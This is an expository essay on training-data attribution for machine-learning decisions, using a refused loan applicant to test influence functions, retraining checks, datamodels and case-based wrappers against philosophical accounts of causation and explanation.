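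The figure is 1/8 because the bank would have to remove seven other defaulters before removing one more changed the decision. The two borrowers who repaid have no responsibility for the refusal, although their files have the largest leave-one-out effects. The claim "these ten files caused the refusal" is true if "caused" means that the refusal depended on the group. It is false under Halpern's modified definition, which yields 45 different causes of eight files each.

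A file's responsibility also depends on which change one imagines. Suppose the bank changes a defaulter's recorded outcome to "repaid" instead of removing the file. Four such changes bring the estimate down to 50%, so each file's responsibility rises to 1/4, even though the actual model and data are the same. Halpern and Pearl accept that causes are relative to the chosen variables, and they regard this as an advantage because it focuses debate on which description of the situation is better. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* makes the same point about influence scores.

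A leave-one-out score also goes wrong when something else would have produced the same effect in the cause's absence. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, yet everyone calls her throw the cause. Halpern gets this result by holding fixed that Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. Training can be similar when the model processes examples one after another. If two files are nearly identical, the first may shift the parameters a good deal and the second, which the model already fits, very little. Retraining without the first file would let the second cause much the same shift, so the first may have almost no leave-one-out effect. Trajectory-based methods add up the effects of the updates that actually occurred, so they come closer to the ordinary idea of a cause here. After many passes through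 the data in random order, though, both files will probably have contributed to the shift.

The choice of causal test can matter for fairness. In a loan example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework*, changing the applicant's gender also changes the result of an intermediate check, and the decision stays the same. If the check is held at its actual result, changing the gender does change the decision. Under a but-for test, gender would therefore not count as a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) criticises counterfactual explanations in AI for relying on that test. It adds that Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit, measure contributions without identifying the causes of a particular event.

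Philosophers are unlikely to settle on one definition of causation soon. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) distinguishes twelve, and Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes an account on which every overdetermining event is a cause, and doing the same for loan files seems reasonable. The accounts built to handle overdetermination all make each defaulter's file a cause or part of one, so the fact that the bank's decision would have been the same without a given file is a weak objection to the officer's list.

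A better objection is that every similar file belongs on the list as much as the ones chosen. With 1,000 comparable defaulters and 200 borrowers who repaid, each defaulter's file has a responsibility of 1/800, so a list of ten leaves out 990 equally responsible files. *LMD3* (2024) calls the belief that a model's behaviour can be traced to specific training examples the "data attribution hypothesis", and points out its unstated assumption that these examples are few compared with the whole training set. That assumption is plausible for a rare fact or a planted backdoor, but probably false for an ordinary refusal.

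### The pattern behind the files

If hundreds of files matter equally, a good explanation might leave out individual files. The philosopher James Woodward (2000) counts a relationship as explanatory if people could in principle use it to control the outcome, because it correctly describes how the outcome would change if something else changed. An influence score has the right form, since it describes how the predicted risk would change if the bank dropped a file. It does not matter that the applicant cannot drop the file.

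But Woodward (1997) also requires the relationship to stay stable while other things vary, and influence scores meet this requirement poorly. Among the 12 borrowers, the effect of removing one defaulter depends on how many others have already been removed, but the rule that predicted risk equals the share of defaulters among comparable borrowers holds throughout. The rule is the better explanation by Woodward's standard, and we can calculate the scores from it.

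Michael Strevens reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes him as starting with everything that influenced an event, then discarding or weakening whatever was not needed for the event to occur. The exact path of a rock affects how a window breaks but not whether it breaks, so an explanation of why the window broke omits the path. The same method would discard the identities of the ten defaulters and keep the fact that more than half of the comparable borrowers defaulted.

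Even a reader who prefers concrete cases needs some of that information. Halpern and Pearl describe an explanation, very roughly, as the least a person must learn, given what they are unsure about, to identify events that suffice for the outcome. An applicant who sees ten defaulters doesn't know how many similar borrowers repaid. If two did, the predicted risk is 83% and the bank refuses. If 90 did, the risk is 10% and the bank approves. The ten files are consistent with both decisions, so telling the applicant how many similar borrowers repaid would help more than showing ten more defaulters.

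### Refused rather than what?

Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative, called the contrast case. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answers that Monash University had invited him. He also likes places with good friends and plenty of trains. This was among the causes of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it does not explain the choice. The philosopher Peter Lipton made this a general condition in 1990. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

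Training examples have trouble meeting this condition when the same model made both decisions. If the applicant asks why the bank refused him but approved his neighbour, both decisions came from a model trained on the same old files. A tool might rank different files at the top for the neighbour, but only because the two applications differ, and that difference is what the applicant wants to know. The same holds if he asks why the bank refused him when it would have approved someone with smaller debts. Training examples do meet Lipton's condition when the contrast is between models. If another bank would have approved the identical application, its different lending history may well be the reason.

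Some people do ask that kind of question. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a language model that outputs what looks like somebody's home address. An auditor wants to know where the address came from. The training document that contains it is a complete and useful answer. The applicant rarely asks this kind of question.

In a 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that people do not expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and favour abnormal causes over merely probable ones. Lewis suggests that people may look for the most remarkable part of a causal history, the most blameworthy part, or the part they can put right. A ranking by influence selects files by the estimated size of their effects, and the file with the largest effect may not be abnormal, remarkable, blameworthy or correctable. Sometimes people mainly want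 to know that a certain cause was absent. For example, ten files cannot establish that ethnicity played no part in a decision, which is what an applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know.

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) examine how a reader might interpret an influential training example. They judge an explanation by the mental model of the AI that a reader forms from it. That model should not conflict with the AI's later behavior. Faithfulness helps an explanation meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

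Their example is a classifier that labels animals as carnivores or non-carnivores. It labels a picture of a cat "carnivore", and an influence method returns a training image of a tiger. A reader may infer that the model relies on something the two animals share, perhaps being in the cat family or having striped fur. The classifier then wrongly labels a lion "non-carnivore", and the method returns the same tiger. This time the reader may contrast the two animals and wonder why the model treated the lion differently. The same image can therefore lead the reader to look for a similarity or a difference, and the reader has to guess which is appropriate.

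Even a correct guess does not identify the relevant property. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish the causes of a representation from the representation itself. In another of their examples, a self-driving car crashes after debris on its camera leads the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50. Someone who hears only about the debris has to guess that the software misread the sign. Similarly, the tiger image affected how the model represents animals but does not reveal that representation. A plus or minus sign beside the image would show whether the tiger supported the answer, but not whether stripes mattered.

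Because this argument relies on an imagined reader, it shows that the misreading is possible but not how common it is. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people test their guesses on further cases. For instance, if the classifier labels a zebra a carnivore, stripes become the likely explanation. The refused applicant could likewise resubmit his application with lower debts or a different postcode. This would be a sensible way to interpret the ten files, but he would then be relying on a counterfactual explanation and might no longer need the files.

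### A cause of the rule or a reason for the decision

Mucsányi and colleagues define attribution as assigning "a reason for a certain event", but then describe attribution methods as finding the features, training samples or parameters that contribute most to a prediction. In everyday speech, contributing to a decision is different from being a reason for it.

A hypothetical loan officer lent money to a restaurant in 1998, lost it, and has refused restaurants ever since. The officer refuses today's applicant because the applicant runs a restaurant, and the 1998 loan explains why the officer has this rule. If the applicant heard only about that loan, he could not work out the rule, since the officer might equally have learned to avoid family firms or borrowers with no savings. Knowing the rule would let him check that it applied to him and ask whether one bad loan was enough to support it.

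Lewis would accept both the old loan and the rule as explanatory. The driver's upbringing made him reckless and his recklessness contributed to the crash, so both belong to the crash's causal history. But the loan and the rule answer different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wesley Salmon with distinguishing the part of an explanation that traces an event's history from the part that describes its internal mechanism. Training examples belong to the history, because they affect the applicant only through the parameters they helped to set. The finished model would make the same decision even if the bank erased every old file.

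The history does help in judging whether the rule deserves to be trusted. If three of the ten files record defaults that never happened, the applicant has a complaint he could not have found by studying his own application. The files are then evidence against the rule, but he still needs someone to tell him what the rule is.

### The argument from precedent

The best defence of using a list of training examples as an explanation is that an explanation need not state a rule. Judges justify decisions by citing earlier cases, and few people think they have failed to give reasons. The practice is fair because it treats like cases alike. A general rule will also have gaps that nobody foresaw, and decided cases can guide judgement where the rule's wording does not settle a question. Case-based reasoning programs openly use earlier cases in this way.

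People also learn rules from instances. Children learn what a dog is by meeting dogs, and a trainee loan officer learns to recognise a doubtful application by reading old ones. Neither could write down a definition that covers every case. The same may be true of a neural network, whose behaviour may fit no rule short enough to state. A one-line reason for refusing a loan, such as "insufficient income", could then be false, and a set of real cases would be a more accurate answer. The applicant could also dispute the comparison, as a lawyer distinguishes a precedent from the case at hand, by replying that these borrowers had all missed earlier payments and he never has.

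This is a strong argument for some displays of past cases, but an influence list lacks several features that make precedent work. The most important is the judge's written reasons, which have no counterpart in a training file. In 1932 the House of Lords allowed a woman to sue the maker of a bottle of ginger beer that, she said, had contained a dead snail. Three years later the Privy Council relied on that ruling in the case of a man whose woollen underwear had given him a skin disease. The cases look unrelated, but a lawyer can connect them because the judgments discuss the fact that both manufacturers had sold goods the consumer had no practical chance to inspect.

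Precedents also bind because they resemble the new case, but a training example can influence a model's decision about a case it does not resemble. Photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish, for example, but would make strange precedents for that decision. Explanations that cite similar examples fit the analogy better in this respect, but they do not guarantee that the model used those examples. A program that reasons from retrieved cases does use cases that resemble the new one.

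A court also expects to hear the precedents on both sides, and in many jurisdictions a lawyer must disclose binding authority that goes against the client. A list of only the ten files that most supported a refusal would leave out borrowers with similar finances who repaid. The bank could easily include them, since the same calculation identifies examples that opposed the decision.

The analogy with case law also depends on what the files record. A precedent is a decision about how to treat someone. A file that ends in "defaulted" records what a borrower did, not a decision that similar people should be refused, so it is closer to evidence than to precedent. Some models, though, learn from the approvals and refusals of past loan officers. The analogy fits these models much better, but there is also a greater danger that they will repeat an old injustice by treating like cases alike.

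### Judged by other people's conduct

The applicant may make the more basic complaint that the bank refused him because ten strangers missed payments, when he has never missed one himself. Experiments can measure how many people find this unfair, but they can't determine whether it is unfair.

One answer is that every prediction about a borrower relies on other borrowers. "Your debts are too high" counts against him only because other people with high debts failed to repay. The ten files show those people, whereas an explanation that cites his debts leaves them out. So if the complaint is sound, it applies to predictive lending in general, and the list has some merit because it reveals the practice.

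The answer is right about the prediction but too hasty about the explanation. When the bank cites his debts, it tells him something about himself, and he can dispute the debts or pay them down. Other people's defaults determine how much debt matters, but whether that rule applies to him depends on his own finances. The ten files contain only the information about other people. The bank could add the rest by marking which features of each file the model matched to his application, although influence scores alone do not identify those features.

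Treating someone as an individual might also require less than the complaint implies. On one view, a bank treats an applicant as an individual if it considers all the relevant information it can reasonably get about him, and it may use statistics to interpret that information. On that view, he can't object merely because strangers' records affected his case, but he can object if the bank ignored his ten years of paying rent on time. Seeing the files could help him argue this, for instance if the borrowers lived in his district but had nothing else in common with him.

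The bank cannot answer the applicant's complaint by comparing its list to legal precedent. A litigant may also lose because of a ruling in a stranger's case, but that ruling settles what anyone in the litigant's position may do or claim. The bank is treating the behaviour of the ten defaulters as a sign of how the applicant will behave. It therefore has to defend that forecast, by showing that borrowers who share the relevant features with him do default more often and that it has not overlooked anything in his record that sets him apart.

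## Retraining tests: does removing the examples change the decision?

The bank can test whether the ten loan files affected the refusal at all. It deletes the files, retrains the model in the same way and gives the new model the same application. If the attribution tool predicted that the applicant's risk would fall by six points, the bank can compare that prediction with the actual change.

Training is partly random, so the bank has to retrain several times. Deleting any ten files may change the risk slightly, so the bank also has to run the same test on ten files picked at random. The list passes if removing its files changes the risk clearly more than removing random files does.

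Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, reports a test of this design. A small language model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". Ten worked examples established the habit, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some of the model's responses that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal removed the responses that had earned the bonus, retrained the model and tested it again. In three runs with different random values, the share of test questions that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference in any run. In one run, "QZXBT" still appeared in about 65% of the tests after the bonus-earning responses were removed, because the worked examples had already taught part of the habit.

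Attribution methods had trouble finding these responses in a closely matched experiment. Several picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance would, but so did a control that ranked the steps only by the size of their gradients, without using any information about the habit. In two of three runs, this control beat every targeted method. Results for single responses were unstable. One method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, when Nautiyal drew a new sample of responses from the same model. A test of loan files needs the same kind of control, because if the same ten files would top the list for every applicant, they hardly explain why the bank refused this one.

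### Grading a method with many retrained models

Researchers usually want to grade an attribution method rather than a single list. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which *MAGIC* computes as follows.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Use the attribution method to predict each of those outputs.
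4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in the right order, and a score near 0 means its predictions were useless. Researchers then average the score over many queries.

Because the score uses only ranks, a method can do well on it while getting the size of every predicted change wrong. If each predicted change were a tenth of the true one, the order would still be perfect. *MAGIC* found that, in practice, the predictions of two leading methods were not of the right order of magnitude. The bank could not use such a method to tell an applicant that the ten files had added six points to his risk.

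The score is also a weak test of a short list. When the bank leaves out a random 1% of its files, each of the ten listed files has a 1% chance of being left out, so most of the retrained models will still have been trained on all ten. A high score shows that the method's estimates are good across the training data. The bank still has to remove those ten files and retrain the model to find out how they affect the decision together.

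### Why early tests went badly

When Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017, they checked the formula against retraining on a network with only 2,600 parameters, and it worked well. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined which other networks it would work for and reached a pessimistic conclusion.

They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, so that they could calculate the Hessian exactly and rule out one source of error. They took the test flower on which the network did worst, estimated the influence of the training flowers on it, and compared the ranking of the most influential sixth with the ranking from actual retraining. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without the penalty. Widening the network from 8 units to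 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. On larger datasets, the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on which test case they chose. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, even the retraining results were noisy, so there was no firm standard to compare the estimates with.

Basu and colleagues blamed much of this on straight-line extrapolation, which should fail where the loss is sharply curved. Two years later, Bae and colleagues disagreed, attributing most of the gap to the formula estimating something other than the result of full retraining. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Basu and colleagues measured the whole gap and attributed much of it to one possible cause, while Bae and colleagues divided it into components. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano,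 Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear, and re-examined the procedures researchers had used to validate the formula. The practical verdict has changed little since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents Bae and colleagues' version as the alternative.

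A further difficulty would remain even with a perfect formula. *MAGIC* splits the expected error of any attribution method into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between training runs

A better method can reduce only the first part. In 2023, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* found that the variation between runs is usually much larger than the effect of removing one example. A single example rarely has a consistent effect on a query.

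Suppose removing one loan file lowers an applicant's predicted risk by 0.1 points on average, while the predicted risk varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the bank would need to train about 3,200 models with the file and 3,200 without it, which is more than any bank would train to defend one example on its list.

### How accurate the estimates have become

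For simple models, estimates of the effect of removing a single example are now very good. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) notes that the ordinary formula tends to underestimate the effect of removals. The formula uses the curvature of the loss on the full dataset, including the part supplied by the removed example. Without that example the loss is flatter, so the minimum moves further than the formula predicts. The paper's correction recalculates the curvature with the example left out. In logistic regression and similar models, this only requires dividing each influence score by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature it supplies.

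In the earlier example, each of the 12 borrowers supplies a twelfth of the curvature, so the correction divides each score by 11/12. For removing one defaulter, this changes the predicted drop in estimated risk from 1.39 percentage points to 1.52, which is exactly right. But the prediction for removing a group is still the sum of the individual corrected scores. For eight defaulters, this gives a risk of 71.2%, whereas retraining gives 50%.

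Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from classifiers of photographs, emails and sounds. In essentially every case the rescaled estimates were close to the retrained results, while the ordinary ones usually fell short. The difference was largest when the model had about as many features as training examples, or more, and it disappeared under a strong penalty on large parameters. They also prove a limit on the error the correction adds for a group, compared with a method that uses more computation to recalculate the curvature for the whole group. The limit grows with the square of the number of examples removed, and it is small only if different examples mostly push the parameters in different directions. Files from near-identical borrowers push them in the same direction, so a list of such files is a bad case for the method. All these classifiers were logistic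 regressions on fixed features, and where a neural network had computed the features, Rubinstein and Hopkins did not retrain it.

*MAGIC* computes the exact influence function for a training run of a whole network, which earlier methods only approximated. It works backwards through the run from the final output, one update at a time, and adds up how much the weight on each example affected the output through each update. When the researchers left out a random 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the score was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The method predicted the sizes of the changes correctly as well as their order.

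These results show that the behaviour of deep networks is regular enough to trace to data, for small changes to that data. The predictions were less accurate when the researchers left out 20% of the data, because the method extrapolates along a straight line. The removals were also random, so the experiments do not establish that the ten highest-scoring examples have the combined effect predicted from their scores. The method requires a smooth training procedure, in which a slight change in an example's weight has a proportionate effect, and many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data's effect during those steps.

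### How many files it takes to reverse a decision

A refused applicant cares more about whether the bank would have approved the loan than about a six-point change. Several research groups have looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal reverses a decision.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) ran this retraining test on CIFAR-10. A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts a network's output for one query from a list of which training images the network saw. To fit these regressions, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a different random half of the data. Each regression gives every training image a weight. The researchers removed the images with the largest positive weights, retrained, and checked whether the networks now misclassified the query on average.

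In a test on 300 images, removing the training images selected using datamodels made the retrained networks get the test image wrong in over 90% of cases. About half the test images needed the removal of 250 training images or fewer, which is half a percent of the data. A quarter needed fewer than 100, and a fifth fewer than 40. Choosing the training images by influence scores or by similarity worked much worse. To reverse a fifth of the decisions, the best of these alternatives needed more than 600 removals per test image, compared with 40 for datamodels. Training 300,000 networks is impractical for most attribution tools, so the top ten examples they identify will probably be further from the ten whose removal would most affect the decision.

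Changing the labels of training images has a larger effect than removing the images. Ilyas and colleagues could reverse half of the decisions by deliberately mislabelling 35 training images. A mislabelled image no longer supports the correct answer and also supports a wrong one. Similarly, in the loan example, recording four defaulters as "repaid" had the same effect as removing eight.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for a search that takes less computation, using logistic regression on text. Their basic method estimates how much each training example raised the predicted probability, then adds examples to a set, largest effect first, until their estimated total effect is enough to move the probability across the threshold. A refined version updates the model as if that set had been removed, recalculates the effects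 and looks for a smaller set within the first. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, later ran both versions on two other tasks. The table gives their results for the refined version, alongside those from datamodels.

| Source | Task | Examples removed | Decisions reversed on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Classifying photographs | 250 or fewer for half the images | Over 90% |
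| Yang and colleagues | Film reviews (word counts) | 151 on average | 78% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tweets (neural features) | 569 on average | 68% |
| Yang and colleagues | Graded essays (neural features) | 135 on average | 8% |
| Su and colleagues | Toxic statements (neural features) | 33, median | 26% |
| Su and colleagues | Logic of sentence pairs (neural features) | 2, median | 0.1% |

The last two columns are best read together. For the sentence pairs, the method proposed a set of examples in 90% of cases, but removing the set almost never changed the decision. Su and colleagues suspect that the method does not suit tasks with more than two possible answers. The median of two examples in that row covers only the very few decisions that did change. The average for the essays also leaves out most decisions, because the method found no set for them.

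Ten is small compared with these numbers. A few decisions depend on ten examples or fewer, but where a search succeeded, the set typically contained between a few dozen and several hundred. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. Even so, the loan officer's sentence would naturally be taken to mean that the bank would have approved the loan without these ten files, which is probably false for most decisions. The bank could defend the weaker claim that these ten raised the risk more than any other ten did. It could also report how many files would have to be removed to change the decision: "we would have approved you if 180 particular files had been missing". Yang and colleagues found that some confident predictions depended on surprisingly few examples, so this number gives a loan officer information that the predicted probability does not. They did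 not test whether a small number is a good warning that a decision is wrong.

One case is as close as the evidence comes to showing that a particular training example caused a decision. A classifier had judged a film review to be negative, although it praised a film that "manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training example reversed the judgement. That example was a negative review of another film, "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy".

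Retraining proves that the decision depended on this review, but not why. The shared words "sex" and "drugs" are a very good guess for a classifier of this kind, but the retraining removed the whole review, including its label and all its other words. Testing the guess would require deleting only those two words from the training review and training again. The reason is harder for the applicant to guess, because a loan file has many entries and any of them might have mattered.

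Yang and colleagues propose that people could contest decisions in this way. A student with a poor grade from an automated essay marker could argue that the few essays behind the grade had been marked wrongly. This is a good idea where there is an independent reason to exclude the examples, such as a recorded default that never happened. Without one, the reversal proves nothing about fairness. A search that can delete whichever files hurt the applicant most will often reverse a refusal, and a similar search could reverse many approvals. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that several sets of examples might each reverse the decision. The applicant would see only the set that the search happened to return. If removing the listed files does not reverse the refusal, they may still have contributed to it, because the remaining files may be enough to produce the same result.

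### Removing whole groups

A decision usually depends on many training examples, so researchers have tried to estimate the effects of groups directly. Much of the work in 2026 tries to correct for the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its examples' individual scores.

Heo and colleagues add a term for interactions. If Δ is the estimated shift in the parameters from removing the whole group, their estimate is

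change in output ≈ sum of the single effects + ½ Δᵀ H_f Δ

where H_f measures how the output itself curves as the parameters move. The extra term is large when the members of a group push the parameters the same way. They tested it on groups of similar examples, which are the hardest case, with models ranging from logistic regression to a medium-sized image network. The correlation between the plain sum and retraining ranged from strong to almost nothing. The extra term improved it in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.67.

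They also show how much redundancy among the highest-scoring examples can hurt performance. From a pool of about 270,000 training examples, they selected 13,534 to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Including the interaction term raised the average to 66.9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 19% correctly when trained on the top-scoring examples and 47% when trained on random ones. This experiment added examples instead of removing them, so it is only indirect evidence about a list of ten.

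Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a sum also doesn't show whether a group with a total effect near zero contains examples that hardly matter or strong examples that cancel out. A hundred files from the applicant's district might seem irrelevant when half raised his risk sharply and the other half lowered it. Their method measures how much the individual effects vary around their average, sorts the group into clusters with similar effects, and reports each cluster's contribution. The contributions still add up to the original total, so a bank could show the split without changing its estimate.

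Choi and colleagues then improve the estimate by giving each cluster its own weight and allowing for the curvature that disappears with the removed examples. In the case of the 12 borrowers, this correction gives 50% for the removal of eight defaulters, which is the true result, while the plain influence function gives 72.2%. Real networks are harder to handle, and for these Choi and colleagues compare their estimates with Bae and colleagues' response function, which keeps the new model close to the old one, rather than with full retraining. Their improvement therefore makes estimates of the response function more accurate, but how far it helps predict the result of full retraining remains open.

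For image generators, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, ask which group of training pictures mattered most, rather than which single picture. A group might be all the pictures of horses or all those in one artist's style. The direct test is to retrain the generator without each group in turn and measure how much less probable a given picture becomes. *GUDA* replaces the retraining with unlearning, a short round of further training that makes the finished model forget one group. This training steers the model's treatment of the forgotten pictures towards what it would have learned from similar pictures in the remaining data. It also penalises any change in how the model treats the remaining pictures.

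On CIFAR-10, this method and actual retraining ranked the same group first for 72.7% of 2,048 generated pictures. The method took about two hours, while retraining took 208. Choosing the class whose pictures looked most similar matched retraining 66.2% of the time and took seconds. The best method that adds up scores for single pictures matched it 71.6% of the time but took 35 hours, so this method's main advantage over it on this easy task is speed. With 16 artistic styles, this method's lead over similarity was wider, at 45.6% against 33.8%.

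The ranking is poor below the first few places. Its correlation with the full ranking from retraining was only about 0.25 on both tasks. The retraining for artistic styles also started from Stable Diffusion, a generator already trained on an enormous collection of images, and left out the style only during later fine-tuning. The model kept whatever it had already learned about that style, so the comparison measures only the effect of the pictures added in fine-tuning.

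A group of training examples can make a better explanation than a list of individual ones. A lender could tell an applicant, "We would have approved you if we had never lent to restaurants," and the applicant could dispute it. But someone has to define the groups in advance. Murata and colleagues deal only with groups that do not overlap, while a borrower may belong to an industry, a district and an age group at once.

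### Letting the examples make the decision

All the methods so far try to work out afterwards how the training examples affected a decision. Su and colleagues instead build a model whose decisions can be traced directly to particular examples. They train a neural network as usual, then replace its final layer with a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box. The classifier uses the numbers the network computes just before that layer, which represent each case as a point in space. With nearest neighbours, for instance, it finds the training examples closest to the query and takes the majority label. A bank whose wrapper used ten neighbours could show an applicant the ten files and truthfully say that it refused the application because the majority, eight of them, ended in default.

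Wrappers reduce accuracy only slightly. Su and colleagues tried three language models on two tasks, recognising toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With nearest neighbours, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original network's and was sometimes higher. The largest drop for any wrapper was 2.8%, with one that groups the training data into a few clusters. However, the kinds of error can change even when overall accuracy barely does. When the wrapper was a decision tree, the share of toxic statements it caught fell by about 10% for one language model and 12% for another. A bank would want to check whether its wrapper misses more defaulters or turns away more reliable borrowers.

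Nearest neighbours also did well in the removal test. For every query, Su and colleagues found a set of training examples whose removal reversed the decision. The median size was 211 for toxic statements and 77.5 for sentence pairs. The sets are this large even though the method consults only the closest examples, because when one neighbour is removed, the next closest replaces it and usually has the same label. So even when ten examples fully determine a decision, removing them may well leave it unchanged.

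The neighbours explain only the last step. Su and colleagues fine-tuned each network on all the training data and left it unchanged during the removal tests, so the deleted examples still shaped the representation after they could no longer vote. The applicant can see that he was placed near eight defaulters, but not which of his details put him there, or which of the bank's other files led the network to treat those details as important. To trace those files, the bank would need to retrain the whole network, which brings back all the earlier difficulties. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that it also applies to Yang and colleagues' experiments.

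If a wrapper uses 500 examples to make a decision but displays only ten, it leaves out most of the basis for that decision. A wrapper that uses only ten can display them all, but may predict less well. The bank must also use the wrapper to decide. If the original network refused the loan and the wrapper only gives the same answer, the wrapper's neighbours explain its own decision and not the refusal.

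### When retraining costs too much

A bank with a simple lending model can run all these tests overnight. For larger models, the computing time depends on how many decisions need checking. *MAGIC* takes three to five times as long as training the model once, which on CIFAR-10 meant 15 minutes on one processor. But each decision needs its own calculation, so explaining a thousand refusals would take as long as several thousand training runs. Older methods need more computation for a single decision, but most of it can be reused for other decisions. The same is true of datamodels. Training the 300,000 networks took roughly a week on eight processors, which was feasible only because each small network trained in 17 seconds.

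Large language models are far outside this range. The Gemma-2B result came from fine-tuning on instruction data, not from repeating pretraining, which uses a much larger body of text. Fully testing which documents a model learned a particular fact from would require repeating pretraining many times.

Two papers try to avoid repeated retraining. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) does one large calculation, requiring about as much computation as training, and then predicts the model's behaviour after any chosen deletion much faster than retraining could. Unlike *MAGIC*, it does not require the query in advance, which would suit a bank that cannot foresee who will complain. Its experiments used microgpt, a very small language model. *STRIDE* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and learns small adjustments to its internal activity that approximate models trained on different subsets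 of the data, without training any of those models. If the approximation is good, group effects can be estimated with little computation. Checking the approximation still requires some actual retraining, at least on models small enough to allow it.

The refused applicant cannot run any version of the test, because every version requires the bank's training files and code. Testing a claim about the particular model that refused him also requires the random values from the original run. An auditor could not run the test for him either unless the bank kept all of these.

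## Content checks: what the top-ranked examples share with the output

A refused applicant who cannot retrain the bank's model can still read the ten files. If the bank refused him because of his debts, he would expect the files to show people with debts. To turn this expectation into a test, researchers choose outputs that depend on a known property, rank the training data by influence on each output, and calculate the share of the top-ranked examples, usually the top ten, that have the property. This share is called the hit rate.

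This check is far easier than retraining, but the result is harder to interpret. A low hit rate may mean that the method ranked the wrong examples, or that the model learned the property from examples that do not display it. A high hit rate is also ambiguous, because a search for similar files that didn't use the model would also find people with debts.

### Outliers and wrong classes

Influence functions did badly in the early checks. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used them to find the most influential training example for each of 10,000 handwritten digits classified by logistic regression. Only 2,704 different examples came up, and many unrelated digits therefore got the same explanation. The model also fitted these examples poorly, giving their recorded labels an average probability of 17%.

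Another of their classifiers predicted the language a surname came from. It labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian, and the most influential training examples included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that it misclassified as Japanese. These names rank highly because the model gets them wrong, so each one still pulls its parameters hard towards "Russian". They probably did support the decision about Vasyukov, but they would also support almost any other decision to label a name Russian.

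Barshan and colleagues' remedy is to divide an example's influence on the query by its effect on the model as a whole:

relative influence of z = (influence of z on the query) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)‖

The denominator is how far the parameters move per unit of extra weight on z. An outlier moves them a long way, so dividing by this distance removes its advantage. For Vasyukov, the new list consisted of names such as Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov. For the digits, the number of different top examples rose to 8,582, and the average probability of their labels rose to 93%.

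Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set two minimal requirements for an explanation by similar examples. The top-ranked example should belong to the class the model predicted, since nobody would accept "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". It should also belong to the same subclass as the query. To test the second requirement, they randomly sorted the original classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top example came from the query's original class. With ten equally common classes, a randomly chosen example would pass either test a tenth of the time, according to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024).

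| Ranking method | Same class as the prediction | Same subclass as the query |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | 78% | 66% |
| Similarity of raw inputs (cosine) | 67% | 62% |
| Similarity of last-layer features (cosine) | 89% | 64% |
| Similarity of gradients (cosine) | 99.6% | 75% |

These are averages over experiments with images, text and tables. Influence functions scored badly because a few examples with very large gradients ranked highest regardless of the query. The cosine avoids this problem because it compares only the directions of two gradients, not their lengths.

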